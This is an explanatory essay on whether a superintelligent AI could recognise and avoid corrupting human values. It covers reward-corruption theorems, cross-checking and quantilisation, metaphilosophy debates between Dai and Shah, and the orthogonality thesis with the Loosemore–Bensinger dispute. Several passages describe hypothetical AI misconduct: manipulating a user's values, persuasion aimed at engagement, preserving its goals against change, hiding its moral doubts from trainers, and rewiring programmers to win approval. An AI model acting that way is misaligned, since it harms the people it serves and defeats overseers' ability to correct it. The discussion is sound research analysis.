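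The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image. Suppose that every day the AI arranges either pastimes or a visit to friends for the teacher, and that she rates pastimes 1 and visits 0. In one world her ratings are accurate. In the mirror world visits are worth 1 and pastimes 0, but corruption has reversed her ratings. The AI receives the same ratings in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. If it arranges pastimes on seven days out of ten, it collects 7 points in the first world and 3 in the second. It could have collected 10 in either, so its regret is 3 in the first and 7 in the second. No strategy can guarantee a regret below 5, which is half the worst strategy's regret of 10. A more intelligent AI faces the same limit because it gets the same data.

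Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because a reward signal that could be corrupt in any way carries no information. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same theorem to show that an AI that knows nothing about a person's planner can't rule out that it will serve that person very badly.

In the worst case, an AI can do almost as badly as possible even if it treats ratings as evidence of what is good instead of trying to get high ratings, although that sounds like the right attitude for an aligned AI. Everitt and colleagues found this even after making the AI's task easier by assuming that only a few situations have corrupt rewards, that good situations are plentiful, and that the AI can go wherever it likes and stay there. With 100 situations that might be corrupt, it could lose 0.99 points per step out of a maximum of 1, even if no more than two of them really were. After looking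 at everything, such an AI normally settles on the situation that seems best, which may be one of the corrupt ones.

### Cross-checking

The AI fails in these cases because it can learn about each situation only by being in it. While the robot is in the shower, it has nothing to check the broken sensor against. Everitt and colleagues therefore considered letting the AI learn about one situation while in another, as when the robot asks a human in the kitchen about the shower. The AI can learn the true reward of a situation if it can observe it from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupt. If at most three sources are unreliable, for example, seven are enough, because at least four will be right and will agree. With this kind of cross-checking, the AI's average regret falls towards zero over time.

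Stories are a promising source of information, because people can tell them almost anywhere about almost anything. Careful human evaluations in a protected setting are another. Watching people act is less useful, because their actions mostly reveal what they think of the situations they can reach from where they are. Everitt and colleagues recommend combining sources, and point out that humans learn their own values from pleasure and pain, the example of others, stories and their parents' judgements.

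An AI could do something similar for the teacher. It could ask her old friends about her new life, read novels about people who withdrew from the world, and look up what she said about such people ten years ago. This would catch many errors, and a superintelligence could consult far more sources than any human adviser.

But the guarantee relies on an assumption about where errors come from. A sensor that fails in the shower distorts everything the robot hears there but still works in the kitchen. A whole town, however, can share a prejudice against immigrants, and then asking seven residents instead of one only makes the mistake look better supported. Everitt and colleagues say that irrational humans and mistaken evaluations probably call for different assumptions. They also leave open what happens when the AI's own actions can change how the reward is corrupted, which is the case that matters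 most for an AI that may be changing the people it consults.

Their other remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra sources. The AI picks at random from all the options whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of choosing the one with the highest. If at most one situation in a thousand is corrupt and the other simplifying assumptions hold, its average regret is at most about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues tried this on a small grid with one corrupt square and up to four good ones. With four good squares, a standard learning algorithm observed an average reward of 0.92, but its true reward was only 0.009. A quantilising agent observed about the same reward, and its true reward was 0.77. With a single good square, the quantilising agent's true reward was 0.05.

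This method limits the damage from corruption without detecting it, but only if good options outnumber corrupt ones among those with high ratings. That may not be true for an AI that searches a billion possible futures, because the highest-rated futures may owe their ratings mostly to error.

### What people would have valued without AI

Another way to detect the AI's influence is to compare people with how they would have been without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence this way in their dynamic-reward model, where an AI's actions can change the reward function a person uses to judge those actions. The baseline is the course her reward function would take if the AI did nothing, and the AI influences her if it makes any other course more or less likely.

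Soon after the teacher gets her assistant, this comparison is fairly practical, because the AI can look at her diaries or at similar people who have no assistant. One forum commenter, responding to Dai's question about accidental corruption, pointed out that as AI becomes part of society, it gets harder to work out what people would have valued if AIs had never existed. People and AIs would be so closely connected that AIs would influence human values in many ways.

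Suppose the teacher's granddaughter grows up forty years later. An AI helped write her schoolbooks, and another introduced her parents to each other. Nobody she knows has grown up without AI, so there is no one to compare her with. A superintelligence could simulate a world without AI, but it would have to guess which books people would have written and which political movements would have succeeded, and small errors could grow over the decades. It could check its model against records from before AI, but there are no records of how the later decades would have gone without it.

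It isn't even clear which world the AI should simulate. A world missing only the granddaughter's own assistant would still have the schoolbooks, but she might never be born in a world without any AI.

Even a reliable answer would show only that AI had changed people's values, not that it had corrupted them. Carroll and colleagues point out that people's values don't necessarily develop well when left alone, and that an AI that judges its actions by the values people would have had without it gives up the chance to help them develop better ones. The commenter added that the same change can count as corruption under one ethical system and improvement under another.

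Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a character called Bob. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he hates at first but would love if he came to believe them. This looks like a clear case of corruption. But if we keep all the numbers and change the story so that Bob hates piano practice until he becomes a pianist, the AI's influence may seem welcome. They conclude that the AI may not be able to tell from the mathematical structure alone which of Bob's reward functions it should serve, even though their model assumes that it knows all of them and how they change.

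### How people manage

Every day, people work out what their friends want, and nobody seriously wonders whether the gambler is anti-rational, so these results may seem to prove too much. The theorems describe what can happen when an AI rules nothing out in advance, and no sensible designer would build one like that. Armstrong and Mindermann say their result is "no reason for despair".

The theorem applies to humans as well as machines, yet humans often agree about what someone wants and when she is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share "normative assumptions", which go beyond a preference for simple explanations and were not learned from observation alone. For example, people might assume that a man who weeps over his losses is not enjoying himself, or that people seldom try to get what they least want.

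Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a more systematic assumption, called resource rationality, which treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and brainpower. For instance, someone who drives towards her old office on a Saturday is following a habit that usually saves her the effort of planning, not acting on a secret wish to go to work. An AI that expects such errors can infer people's goals even from plans that failed, and can give more weight to decisions they thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because the AI starts by trying to make sense of people as rational creatures.

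Armstrong and Mindermann had been less hopeful about related ideas. They thought that explaining biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced would be extremely difficult in practice, and that it wrongly assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Resource rationality doesn't have to rely on evolution's goals, so the second objection does not defeat it. But it works better for the gambler, who bets on impulse and later regrets it, than for the convert, who thought about her new religion for a year. If the believers controlled what she read during that year, her long deliberation is poor evidence that she chose freely.

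An AI could also learn normative assumptions from people. Novels, court judgments and advice columns contain many opinions about who is addicted, who has been brainwashed and who has simply grown up. Later sections consider how well language models understand these judgments. Strictly speaking, expressing an opinion is also behaviour, so the AI still has to assume that these opinions are roughly right, rather than just predict them. But that assumption is modest, and the AI's designers can build it in.

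Learning from people's judgements works best where people agree. An AI taught by the convert's priest would approve of her change, one taught by her brother would not, and one taught by both would learn only that they disagree. The AI must also learn from people whose judgement it hasn't already altered. Opinions from before AI are safer in that respect, but they include some that most people now reject, such as those of the bigot's town.

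### What greater intelligence adds

More intelligence helps only when competing interpretations of a person lead to different predictions. If the teacher's doctor thinks she is happy and her sister thinks she is lonely and hiding it, they should expect different reactions from her when her old friends call. A superintelligence could find that difference and many subtler ones. It could also identify biases that psychologists have missed, compare more sources, and perhaps read some of what it needs from her brain. For the wireheader, the gambler and Elsa, this knowledge and a few assumptions that almost everyone shares would probably be enough, so Premise 2 is plausible in such cases.

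Greater intelligence doesn't help the AI choose between interpretations of the change in the teacher that agree about everything she will ever do, say or feel. Suppose the AI knows that she will be content for the rest of her life, that she would have been equally content with her friends, and that each version of her would pity the other. Her brother might call the change corruption and her neighbour might call it a well-earned rest, even if both accept all of these predictions. If there is a right answer, the AI would need moral reasoning to find it, and skill at prediction does not guarantee skill at moral reasoning.

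## Whether skill at philosophy grows with other abilities

Suppose the retired teacher asks her AI whether she owes anything to strangers in need. The AI answers that a century ago she would never have heard of these people and so would have had no duty to help them, and that better news coverage alone can't create a duty. She is convinced and cancels her donations. Every factual claim in the argument may be true, and the AI may sincerely accept the argument. To know whether the AI has enlightened or misled her, someone has to answer a question of moral philosophy, which is whether what a person owes depends on what she knows and can do.

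An AI could try a thousand versions of an argument on simulated readers and keep the one that changes the most minds, but it has no comparable test for whether the argument is sound. Logic can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the doubtful part of the teacher's argument is a premise. An AI could still avoid some bad persuasion without doing any philosophy, for example by never inventing statistics and never raising a subject when she is tired. Such rules would not stop it from persuading her with a wrong argument made honestly and calmly.

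Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, gives manipulation as a leading example of a philosophical matter where an AI's mistakes could do permanent damage. He argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that even a fairly low standard of safety requires superintelligent AIs to extend our concept of manipulation in ways we would endorse, including to cases we can't understand.

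### Why Dai wants a theory of philosophy

Dai thinks an AI could distinguish good arguments from merely persuasive ones if people first made enough progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophical reasoning is and what makes it go right. His *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) explains why this is hard.

He describes philosophy as what people do with confusing questions they have no established method for answering. It is also how they cope with distributional shift, when they notice they are confused and stop to think. This is extremely slow, and people have worked on some problems for thousands of years without reaching a final answer.

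A proof can end an argument in mathematics, perhaps after a few rounds of finding and repairing mistakes, but in philosophy there may be no number of rounds that is always enough. Dai compares philosophy to a theoretical machine, described by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, that can change its earlier output. The machine has solved a problem once it stops making changes and its final answer is right. Even if it is certain to reach that point eventually, an observer can't tell whether it already has.

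Developers might hope to do without a theory by training an AI to imitate philosophers. Dai divides a philosopher's work into three parts: thinking up arguments, evaluating them, and changing in response, which alters how the philosopher thinks up and evaluates later arguments. An AI could perhaps learn from examples how to evaluate arguments, and developers could then search for the ones it rates most highly. But there is little data on how people come up with new ideas, and the changes in a philosopher's mind are hidden. Dai does not see how anyone could be confident that leaving out these two parts is safe. The search could also turn up adversarial examples, which in this case are arguments that exploit a flaw in the evaluator.

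A commenter proposed building better and better models of philosophical reasoning, checking them against human reasoning they had not seen, and acting only in ways that most of the models find acceptable. Dai replied that this could work but was much riskier than the alternatives, because the models might fail on whole classes of problems that nobody has thought of or would therefore test. He would rather put the best AI researchers and philosophers in a safe environment, free from time pressure, and let them decide what to delegate.

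Dai writes in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, and that this may take at least several decades. The estimate is rough because he bases it on the pace of comparable fields such as the philosophy of mathematics.

### Five routes to a good future

Dai had set out the wider problem in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), arguing that a good long-term future seems to depend on getting many hard philosophical questions right. He had thought of three ways this could happen, and others had added two.

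He claims that people's own weaknesses, competition and the difficulty of coordinating make it hard to follow any of these routes without something going wrong, but he doesn't refute each one separately. The last column of the table draws partly on what he says elsewhere.

| Route | What would have to happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answers first | People solve all the important philosophical problems and program the solutions into the AI | Philosophy is too slow |
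| Metaphilosophy first | People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI | Metaphilosophy is itself a hard philosophical problem, and few people work on it |
| Learning from humans | The AI learns philosophical reasoning from people or uses simulations of them | Data are scarce, and part of the reasoning is hidden |
| Long reflection | The world stops technological progress after AI but before colonising space, and people spend thousands or millions of years on philosophy | Everyone has to agree to stop |
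| Corrigible AI | AIs protect users who care about philosophy, and secure their share of the universe, until someone solves the problems | The AIs may fail to protect these users' values, or a lack of philosophical knowledge may cause a disaster first |

One reader called this an argument from lack of imagination, since nobody can prove that there are only five routes. Dai answered that he had never claimed there were, but that if people work on a problem for years and every plausible approach looks difficult, that is some evidence that the problem is hard. The reader accepted this but suggested that AI safety might still succeed with its foundations unfinished, and gave an example from physics. Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach to quantum theory for years because of a mathematical inconsistency. That approach went on to produce the most precise theory in physics, although the inconsistency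 is still there.

Another reader asked whether getting the philosophy right is necessary for a pretty good future or only for the best possible one. Dai admitted there was a significant chance that people will get lucky and that a pretty good future won't require solving very hard problems, but he didn't want to rely on it.

This distinction matters for value corruption because an AI doesn't need a complete moral theory to see that the wireheader is worse off, but it may need to know much more philosophy to judge its own argument about duties to strangers.

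### Dai and Shah on what AI will be good at

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drafted a discussion of Dai's post for his digest, the *Alignment Newsletter*. He wrote that he was most optimistic that corrigible AI would "just work", because enough of the people overseeing the AIs would care about getting philosophy right, but that he was very uncertain. His exchange with Dai under *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* is the fullest debate on whether AI will be as good at philosophy as at other things.

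Dai objected that the overseers' values might become corrupt before they finished. Shah answered, much as CyberByte had, that overseers who care about philosophy will think about value drift, since many people already do. If they tell the AI about it and are cautious enough, a corrigible AI will take care not to corrupt their values. Shah thought it fairly unlikely that the AI would fail at this.

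Dai replied that people can want to be cautious without knowing how. If AI companies compete for customers, their AIs may serve users who have no interest in caution. If the AIs obey overseers instead, the overseers gain enormous power, which might corrupt them in another way. He also warned that an AI's questions could corrupt the person answering them. Shah granted that the overseers' power was a problem, but thought that people could work on the other problems with AI's help. The AI could hold back its risky questions until it and the overseers had a theory of value corruption.

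Shah and Dai disagreed most about this. Shah assumed that AI could help produce such a theory. Dai thought that if people had made little progress in metaphilosophy by the time AI reached human level, the AI probably couldn't help much either, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology.

Shah pointed out that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so the question is whether AI would make the gap grow faster than it would have anyway. Suppose that without AI, engineers would invent a dangerous machine in 50 years, and philosophers would need 40 years to work out how people should use it. If AI makes everyone ten times faster, the answer takes four years and the machine takes five. But if AI makes engineers ten times faster and philosophers only twice as fast, the machine takes five years and the answer takes 20. The example shows why Shah could expect rapid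 technological progress without expecting the problem to get worse, although even in the first case people would have only one year to absorb the answer instead of ten.

Shah did not expect the gap to change much, mainly because he thought that if powerful AI came soon, developers would probably produce it in a way that resembles how humans came about. Its mix of abilities should then be roughly human. He thought the gap might even shrink. Animals have some technical ability but no philosophical ability, and humans are only just capable of philosophy, so there may be more room for improvement in philosophy. He called these intuitions extremely fragile and probably wrong.

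Dai agreed that AI might acquire philosophical ability this way, since humans acquired it for reasons nobody understands. But he thought it risky to depend on something nobody can explain, and Shah called this a strong argument for Dai's side. Shah's comparison with animals can also support the opposite conclusion. If humans can barely do philosophy, an AI that learns from their books has fewer good examples.

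Shah and Dai also disagreed about data. Shah suggested that philosophy might be easier to automate than much of technology, because real-world experiments are slow while much philosophical writing is already on the internet. Dai guessed that there is at least ten times as much scientific and engineering writing, and Shah replied that this would only continue the present imbalance. Dai's main point was that scientists and engineers can check ideas against experiments, simulations and real-world results. These checks expose mistakes, as when a badly designed bridge falls down, so developers can push AI much harder in technology without losing track of whether it is right. Shah accepted this for AIs that work on problems directly. But he thought AIs would probably have to work through something like human reasoning, because there is too little data for the direct method, and he was less sure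 that technology would benefit more in that case.

Dai also argued that people invest far more in technology than in philosophy, and he expected developers to do the same with AI's abilities. He conceded this was more a reason for general pessimism than for favouring one approach over another, which Shah said was basically his response. Dai has since complained that companies' alignment teams have almost no professional philosophers to advise them, which he compared to building a particle collider with engineers but no physicists. A philosopher replied that at least a few philosophers work on alignment at Anthropic.

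Dai asked how people could know whether an AI that seemed good at philosophy was helping them or leading them astray. Shah had no answer in the exchange. He offered some historical evidence: over the past few centuries, philosophical progress seems to have improved the world faster than technology has created new moral dangers. But he acknowledged that people whose values had been corrupted would probably say the same. He took the words "just work" out of his newsletter but remained optimistic.

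Paul Christiano had described a more general form of the same problem. He thought that, compared with humans, AI might be better at tasks with rapid feedback than at tasks without it, and he listed moral and philosophical competence as related to this. On his account, philosophy could be hard for AI just because philosophers wait a long time to find out that they were wrong, if they find out at all. Dai has since cited lack of feedback and training data as reasons AI could be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy.

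### Whether philosophy is like other sciences

Dai's pessimism depends on philosophy being unusual. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) explores what follows if it isn't. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, holds that philosophy is a science and differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. In his view, its methods overlap with theirs, and it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than occasional leaps by geniuses. If so, an AI that can automate science should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post nevertheless concludes that Dai is more likely to be right.

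One reply under the post was that mathematicians have logic and set theory, and scientists have a formal theory of how to learn from evidence. These are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Another reply was that scientists can take their categories for granted. A geometer defines a point and moves on, while a philosopher may have to ask what makes a definition good. Disputes about whether an AI manipulated the teacher are often of this kind, since everyone may agree on what the AI told her but disagree about whether to call it "manipulation".

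Wittgenstein thought the proper job of philosophers was to clarify language. If he was right, one commenter suggested, AI may soon be about as good at philosophy as the best humans, because language models already clarify and criticise writing well. Such an AI could help the teacher see exactly what she is assuming about strangers, but she would still have to decide whether to go on assuming it.

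Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of philosophy by default. A superintelligence would know how humans extend their concepts to new cases, so he worries more about whether it would be disposed to do philosophy that way. He speaks of "human-like" philosophy because he thinks there may be no objectively correct method, especially in ethics. In that case, learning philosophy would be more like growing up in a culture than like learning mathematics.

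If the truth about the teacher's duties depends on what people would conclude under certain conditions, an AI that is good at predicting people already has much of the skill it needs. *Can AI do philosophy?* by Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point. However, someone still has to choose those conditions.

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous writer and former visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, argues that evolution made people intelligent because intelligence helped them reproduce, and that philosophical knowledge followed without ever being selected for. People know, for example, that the universe didn't begin five minutes ago complete with false memories, though no experiment could show it. If general intelligence gave humans this ability, it may give it to AI too, and developers can aim for it deliberately. Philosophy also needs no laboratory, so AIs could make progress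 quickly. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions.

The evolutionary comparison shows that philosophical ability can arise without anyone aiming at it, but not how much will arise or whether it will keep up with technical ability. As Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges, careful reasoning may only make someone's beliefs more consistent. An AI that assumes only contentment matters could reason without mistakes and still end up approving of the wireheader.

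### How to measure it

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, so developers can let an AI attempt each theorem a million times, reward the attempts that pass, and report how many theorems it proved. Nobody can write a similar program to check whether the teacher owes money to strangers.

Evidence about current models' philosophical ability is correspondingly weak. Bentham's Bulldog finds their answers better than those of most undergraduates but worse than those of doctoral students or professional philosophers. This is one reader's impression, formed without a set of questions or independent graders. Even in a careful exam, the best answers would be hard to grade. Graders can spot a contradiction or a missed objection, but they can't simply mark a conclusion right or wrong when competent philosophers disagree about it. Carlsmith contrasts this with forecasting, where researchers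 can't yet check a prediction about the next decade but can grade the same forecaster on last year's events. Ethics doesn't allow even that, because researchers can't check whether a settled opinion is true.

Bentham's Bulldog describes two ways round this. In one, human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, without rewarding agreement, and developers use the grades to train AIs that are somewhat better than the graders. Each generation of AIs then grades the next. This depends on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce, as many readers can see that Parfit's work is excellent without being able to write it. But errors could build up. If the first graders are slightly too impressed by elegance, every later generation may learn to be more elegant without becoming more accurate. A writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people interested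 in effective altruism, fears that training AIs in philosophy would make them better at persuading people of false positions. In a Forethought podcast, the interviewer Fin Moorhouse also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

The other proposal, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is that developers would build several superintelligences that reason in different ways. One might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases and another to simple principles. Developers would test them on questions with known answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then trust the best performers on questions that nobody can check.

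This is a stricter test than asking philosophers for their opinion, because a model can't pass it by sounding wise. But suppose two of the AIs forecast elections equally well, and one tells the teacher that distance makes no difference to what she owes others, while the other says it does. Their forecasts give her no reason to prefer either answer. The best methods for physics may also be wrong for ethics, and Bentham's Bulldog accepts that an AI might need the right moral intuitions to begin with. Agreement among very different AIs would be more encouraging, but only if their makers had not all trained them to avoid the same unpopular answers. The Forethought episode also raises the possibility that developers who weed out moral conclusions that seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre.

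### When alignment training discourages doubt

Dai has more recently described a conflict between making an AI aligned and making it good at philosophy. Philosophers disagree about what values are, and every theory faces serious objections. Dai concludes that anyone who understands the subject, including an AI, should be uncertain about it. Some of the theories that remain possible imply that an AI shouldn't always serve human wishes. If there is an objective morality, for example, it might sometimes require something else. Or an AI's real values might be those it would reach through its own reflection, which might differ from anyone's instructions. A philosophically competent AI therefore couldn't be certain that serving its principal is right.

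Alignment training aims to make the AI serve its principal reliably, so it may penalise this doubt. Dai suggests the AI might then adopt a strong form of anti-realism, which leaves no moral facts for its instructions to conflict with. It might instead profess uncertainty about ethics in general but avoid applying it to its own values, or keep its doubts and learn to hide them. He sees a similar tension in corrigibility, since a corrigible AI would often have to accept correction from people who are wrong about very important matters. He described the argument as a recent realisation and was unsure how much weight to give it.

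If Dai is right, the same training that gives an AI good motives could make it worse at recognising corruption. An AI trained to believe that there are no moral facts might tell the teacher that her new outlook can't be worse than her old one, only different. It could be sincere and very intelligent and still miss the problem, because its training rewarded it for not thinking about such questions.

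The conflict between uncertainty about ethics and obedience is weaker than it first appears. A doctor can be unsure whether any moral theory is true and still serve her patients faithfully, and an AI could similarly admit uncertainty about ethics and still follow instructions if its developers rewarded both candour and obedience. Someone who replied to Dai questioned whether a single AI has to do everything. Some systems could do philosophical research without thinking of themselves as agents with values at stake, while others used the results to plan on behalf of people and others simply followed instructions. The person who suggested this wasn't sure it would remove the conflict. The research system could at least doubt things without acting on its doubts, but the planning system would still need enough judgement to use the research well.

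### Waiting for better assistants

Another answer is to postpone the philosophy. A philosopher who now works full-time on AI safety told Dai on the EA Forum that developers should build corrigible assistants with no philosophical views of their own to act on. These assistants could map the possible views on a question, the objections to each view, the replies to those objections, and so on. Human philosophers spend whole careers filling in a small part of this map, and they make mistakes, so later philosophers can't fully rely on their work.

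The philosopher took the difficulty seriously. Parfit spent decades trying to settle the foundations of ethics in *On What Matters* and convinced few of his colleagues. In some fields, philosophers have proved that every possible theory has some unpleasant consequence. The philosopher saw this as a reason to wait for AI's help, while Dai thought it was a reason to slow AI down.

Dai also doubted that the map would be enough. It grows exponentially, so if every argument has three replies and each of those has three more, the tenth round alone contains 59,049. Someone has to judge which branches are worth following, and philosophers who have read the same literature still reach different conclusions. People who are short of time will be tempted to let the AI draw the conclusion for them. Dai argues that if the world pauses AI development later instead of now, it will probably pause with AIs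 that are much better at technology and at manipulating people than at the fields where the world most needs help. His conversation with Forethought also covers the possibility that a good future may depend less on philosophers agreeing than on well-designed institutions.

Carlsmith would leave many philosophical questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space, until AIs can help with them. He argues that people have always had to act without knowing the whole path, and that AI doesn't change this. He makes an exception for manipulation, because people would rely on the assistants' judgement about it from the start. An assistant that maps the arguments about strangers for the teacher has to choose which objections to describe first, how forcefully to put them and when to stop. She could ask a second assistant to check the first, but if the same company trained both, they may share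 blind spots.

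## Whether understanding human values makes an AI care about them

Suppose the retired teacher's AI assistant knows which arguments would enlighten her, which would mislead her, and how each would affect her over the next ten years. Premise 3 is that an aligned superintelligence would care about these effects. The more general question is whether knowing that an action would corrupt someone gives an AI any reason not to take it.

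A confidence trickster can understand what his victims value without caring about it. But he has only human intelligence, and some people have argued that a far more intelligent mind could not remain indifferent to the values it understood.

### Intelligence and goals

People who doubt that understanding human values would make an AI care about them usually appeal to the orthogonality thesis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the claim that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A superintelligence could therefore have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or of calculating digits of pi forever.

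Bostrom allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. These exceptions don't help the teacher, because an AI that wanted only to keep her using it for as many hours as possible could understand value corruption perfectly and use that understanding to corrupt her values. A commenter in the forum discussion *How Might an Alignment Attractor Look like?* made the same point about deception, saying that an AI that understands human values well can tell which actions would look bad to people and provoke resistance.

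Such an AI would also have a reason to stay as it is. Bostrom argues that agents with almost any final goal should want to protect it from change, because a future self with a different goal would stop working towards the present one. If the AI came to want what was good for the teacher, she might spend fewer hours with it. Bostrom mentions that an agent could have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming one that acts from compassion, but an AI with that goal would already care about something close to being good.

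The thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones a company is likely to build. It is as compatible with a superintelligence that cares deeply about the teacher as with one whose goal is to count sand, though Bostrom adds that giving an AI the goal of caring about the teacher might not be easy in practice.

*Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower, more practical thesis. It argues that superintelligent agents with essentially any goals can exist in our universe, and that if humans can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely wide range of goals. It argues that the same holds for any superintelligence humans could build, directly or indirectly. These claims are about what people could build. They don't establish how often a given training method would produce an AI that understands people but is indifferent to them, which depends on how the AI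 works.

### Loosemore and Bensinger

People were arguing about this before capable language models existed. In a well-known cautionary tale, programmers tell a superintelligence to make humans happy, and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, objected in an online essay that this machine would have to be smart enough to outwit the whole human race, yet unable to see anything wrong with a plan for happiness that everyone on Earth is begging it to drop.

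In a LessWrong reply in September 2013, Rob Bensinger agreed that a superintelligence would understand what its makers meant, perhaps better than they did, but argued that it might not care. The makers have to write the AI's first goals while it is still too simple to understand them fully, and the superintelligence it becomes acts on those goals. The makers can't consult that superintelligence when they write them.

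Programmers could instead tell the early AI to adopt good values once it is clever enough to know what they are. Bensinger thought this only moved the problem, because someone still has to specify, in terms the early AI can use, what it should look for. If that specification is slightly wrong, the later AI may fully understand the mistake and still not want to correct it.

Loosemore gave the fullest statement of his case at a Stanford symposium in March 2014, six months after Bensinger's reply. He also complained that Bensinger had answered a different argument, that an AI too stupid to understand an order to be friendly would be too stupid to be dangerous. Loosemore said his own point was about inconsistency.

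In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) argued that any superintelligence would know it can make mistakes, because its concepts are sometimes vague, its probabilities may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short. If its programmers protest that they never meant it to put people on a dopamine drip, their protest is strong evidence that its reasoning went wrong. An AI that carries on regardless must be treating its conclusions as beyond question, an assumption Loosemore named the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that no coherent AI could accept this doctrine while knowing that it makes mistakes, and that an AI that noticed the contradiction would redesign itself to take much more context into account. In the paper's abstract, the AI makes itself safe, but in a forum version, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore wrote only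 that it would "(probably)" become safer.

The main objection is that the AI doesn't have to believe it is infallible. In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a discussion of Loosemore's paper, one commenter pointed out that the AI can listen to the protests, believe them, and conclude that its programmers now regard its goal as a mistake. That conclusion changes what the AI does only if one of its goals makes their opinion matter.

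Loosemore replied that an AI with such a crude planning system would never become dangerous, because it would behave incoherently throughout its development and learn too little to outwit anyone. That would be true of an AI that misread every instruction and piece of evidence as badly as it misread "happy". But if an AI's goal is to produce a certain brain chemistry, the drip is a good plan, and carrying it out successfully is no sign that the AI would be bad at physics or strategy.

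### Which designs each argument fits

Loosemore thought his opponents had only one kind of machine in mind, one that stores knowledge as explicit statements and chooses whatever scores highest by a formula. He preferred a design he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Neural networks and brains are closer to this design. He counted about seven billion people as generally intelligent systems of this second kind, and no generally intelligent machines of the first.

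The difference matters because an AI of the second kind might have no single goal for a programmer to get wrong. The programmers' protest would be one of thousands of considerations, and it could change the AI's decision. But Loosemore's seven billion examples include confidence tricksters, who also weigh many considerations at once but give their victims' interests little weight.

| Where the AI's motives come from | What it does when its makers object to the drip |
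|---|---|
| A fixed goal about brain chemistry | Treats the objection as a possible obstacle |
| A fixed goal of doing what its makers tell it | Reconsiders what they meant, but may ignore everyone else |
| Many considerations that it weighs together | Gives the objection whatever weight its design or training has produced |

Bensinger's argument best fits the AI with the brain-chemistry goal, while Loosemore's fits the AI that follows instructions and may fit the one that weighs many considerations. A language model is a neural network, and nobody writes its goals as a formula. Its developers can also use its understanding to shape its behaviour. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises its own answers using written principles, and developers train it on the results. This process is a little like the self-correction Loosemore described, but it happens because developers have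 connected the model's understanding to its training.

Loosemore also discussed a safeguard directly relevant to value corruption, in which programmers add code that checks the AI's plans against their intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment, had warned that an AI built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why an AI that is supposed to check before acting would rewire anyone without asking first. This is a good answer if rewiring is a single step that the programmers can refuse. It is weaker against gradual change, because the programmers could approve every step, as Gandhi could accept every pill.

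### Whether moral truth would move it

Moral realists have another reason to hope that understanding leads to caring. A superintelligence that discovered the moral facts might also be moved by them, because anyone who really understands that an act is wrong may have a motive not to do it. Such an AI would stop corrupting people once it understood why corruption is wrong, whatever its makers had told it to do.

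Parfit's example of a strange preference has become a test case for this argument. He imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except that he never cares about those on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday, although he knows the agony will feel just as bad on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because the man could still be excellent at planning and prediction, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. An AI could similarly be intelligent in this sense but lack whatever further ability it takes to understand moral facts.

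One moral realist on the EA Forum doubts that an AI could be highly intelligent yet unable to reason about ethics. The realist argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus and that no bachelor is married. It can't learn such things by observation alone, so it must have a general ability to reason abstractly, and the realist sees no reason why this ability wouldn't extend to ethics. On this view, an extremely intelligent AI would see that paperclips are not worth pursuing, just as people can see that it makes no difference whether a pain falls on a Tuesday.

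A commenter replied that false moral views, unlike false mathematics, may contain no contradiction for reasoning to expose. She compared the possible sets of beliefs to a spider's web with many centres, each of which is consistent. Reasoning leads a thinker towards one of these centres, but which one depends on where the thinker starts, and nothing shows which is true. The realist answered that reasoning does more than make existing beliefs consistent, since people sometimes come to see that a thing is not worth wanting. Neither had a way to test this on an AI.

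Hume held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. If he was right, an AI could discover that corrupting its human teacher's values is wrong and still have no motivation to avoid it. Many moral realists reject Hume's view, but Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on it. He writes that even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override that motivation.

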